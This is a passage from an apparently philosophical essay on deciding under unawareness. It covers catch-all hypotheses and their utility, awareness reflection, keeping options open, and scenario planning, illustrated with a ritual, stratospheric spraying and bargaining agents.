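Suppose a sunrise is worth 10, the ritual reduces the day's reward by 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Performing the ritual every day is worth $9/(1-0.9) = 90$. If the tribe's model is right, skipping it once means a day without sun and a return to the ritual tomorrow, which is worth $0.9 \times 90 = 81$. If the sun rises anyway, the tribe can give up the ritual for good, which is worth 100. Even if the tribe sets $v^*$ at exactly 100 and expects no surprises from the ritual itself, it should skip the ritual only if it thinks the chance of a surprise is above 47 per cent. A tribe that has never seen its model fail has little reason to think a surprise is that likely.

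The tribe also has no way to know that 100 is the right value. Because $v^*$ is the same for every action, an unexplained result from a new recipe counts as much as one from a new virus. A more realistic agent would need a separate value for each kind of experiment, based on how surprises of that kind have turned out before.

### What is the unknown worth?

The agent could also add "something else" to its list of hypotheses. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. We have seen that it makes no predictions, and to use it in a decision, the agent must also assign it a utility.

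Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent could understand what they call an objective catch-all, a hypothesis containing every possibility the agent has left out. To know what remains after removing the possibilities it has listed, the agent would need some grasp of the set of all possibilities. Guerdjikova and colleagues reach a related result in their formal theory, where an event that includes everything an agent is aware of "and possibly more" may have no negation. Subtracting the probabilities of the listed possibilities from 1, the usual way to find a catch-all's probability, then has no clear meaning. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls and argues that becoming aware of something is always a refinement, in which the agent learns to distinguish possibilities it previously treated as one.

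Steele and Stefánsson prefer a subjective catch-all, which stands only for what the agent suspects it may have missed. They apply it to a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose the foreseeable results are worth 20 on average compared with not spraying, and there is a 10 per cent chance of some effect that nobody has thought of. If that effect has utility $u$, spraying is worth

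$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1\,u$$

and a policymaker should reject it if $u$ is below −180. So a policymaker can reject a plan that looks good on every listed possibility and still maximize expected utility.

The objection is that nothing determines $u$. The utility of an uncertain event is an average over the ways it could happen, and here the agent can't name any of them. The policymaker's choice doesn't help much either, because rejecting the plan is consistent with a 10 per cent chance of something worse than −180 or a 1 per cent chance of something worse than −1,980.

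Steele and Stefánsson reply that ordinary reasoning has the same feature. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may consider "some unusual incident on the road" without imagining a flock of swooping magpies, and can still use experience to give such an incident a probability and a utility. Similarly, a policymaker could judge the unknown effects of spraying from earlier technologies' unforeseen effects, many of which were harmful.

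This answer works well for the cyclist, who has made many similar trips. It works less well for the policymaker, because the result depends on which technologies count as similar to spraying. The engineers who first connected computers in the 1960s did not foresee that people would be able to look up most of human knowledge on their phones, which few people consider a disaster. A policymaker who compares spraying with computers will give $u$ a much higher value than one who compares it with the coal-burning factories that changed the climate. The comparison gives the catch-all a utility, but reasonable people can disagree about that utility by enough to reverse the decision.

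### Deciding with an incomplete list

Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, argues that an agent can't know whether its list of possibilities is incomplete. Rathke assumes that everything the agent knows is true, and that it also knows whatever follows from what it knows. Let $\Omega$ be the event that contains all possible states, and suppose the agent knew that it did not know $\Omega$. By the first assumption, it does not know $\Omega$. But $\Omega$ follows from everything, so by the second assumption it does know $\Omega$, which is a contradiction.

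Rathke's proof shows only that no agent can know that it knows nothing. Rathke treats knowing $\Omega$ as knowing everything, but by the second assumption, an agent that knows anything at all knows $\Omega$. An agent can still have good evidence that its list of possibilities is incomplete. If it overlooked something important in most earlier decisions of similar novelty or complexity, it should expect to have done so again.

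Steele and Stefánsson propose a requirement they call awareness reflection for an agent that expects to become more aware. The agent's present probabilities should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, if it expects to be just as rational and well informed then. Suppose someone gives sunshine a probability of 0.4 but is sure that they will give it 0.3 once they have thought of more kinds of weather. They would pay 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if the sun shines and later sell it for 0.30, losing 0.10 whatever the weather.

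Awareness reflection allows an agent to expect that it will violate reverse Bayesianism. Someone who gives sun and cloud a probability of 0.4 each may think it equally likely that these will become 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. The expected probabilities are still 0.4 each, as awareness reflection requires, but the person is certain that the ratio will change, which violates reverse Bayesianism. Awareness reflection also doesn't constrain an agent that can't predict its later probabilities at all.

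A similar principle applies to preferences. If you expect to prefer staying at home once you have thought of more possibilities, you should not pay now to commit yourself to going to the beach, because you would be paying to decide with less understanding. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a forum post, applies this argument for keeping options open to agents that commit to a plan at the start and follow it whatever they learn. Such a commitment helped in counterfactual mugging, where the agent knew every possible outcome before the coin toss, but it is riskier for someone who may discover an important rule halfway through a board game. The post discusses this risk for AI systems that commit to a bargaining strategy before they have conceived of what the other side might consider fair.

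Keeping options open also makes the decision less sensitive to the catch-all's utility. Suppose a small trial of the spraying plan lowers utility by 3 and would reveal the unknown effect in time to stop. For any negative $u$, the trial's expected utility is $0.9 \times 20 - 3 = 15$, which is better than doing nothing and, if $u$ is below −30, better than spraying at once. Two policymakers who put $u$ at −100 and −300 would disagree about whether to spray if no trial were available, but both would choose the trial.

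The trial helps only if the unknown effect shows up on a small scale and early enough. Waiting has unknown effects too, since a warming climate may also have effects that no one expects, and some options disappear while the agent waits.

Seeking surprises makes sense when a bad one would do little harm. We go to film festivals partly to discover kinds of film we didn't know existed, and the worst likely result is a dull evening. An agent facing an unfamiliar danger that it might not survive has much less reason to seek surprises.

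Planners also try to make their lists more complete before they decide. In scenario planning, they choose a few factors that matter most, such as population growth and technological change for future emissions, and combine extreme values of each. Steele and Stefánsson interpret this as an attempt to ensure that later discoveries add detail without changing the ranking of options. The method can still miss a factor altogether. For example, a conservationist could consider every combination of rainfall and the moth's appetite for cactus without asking what else the moth eats.
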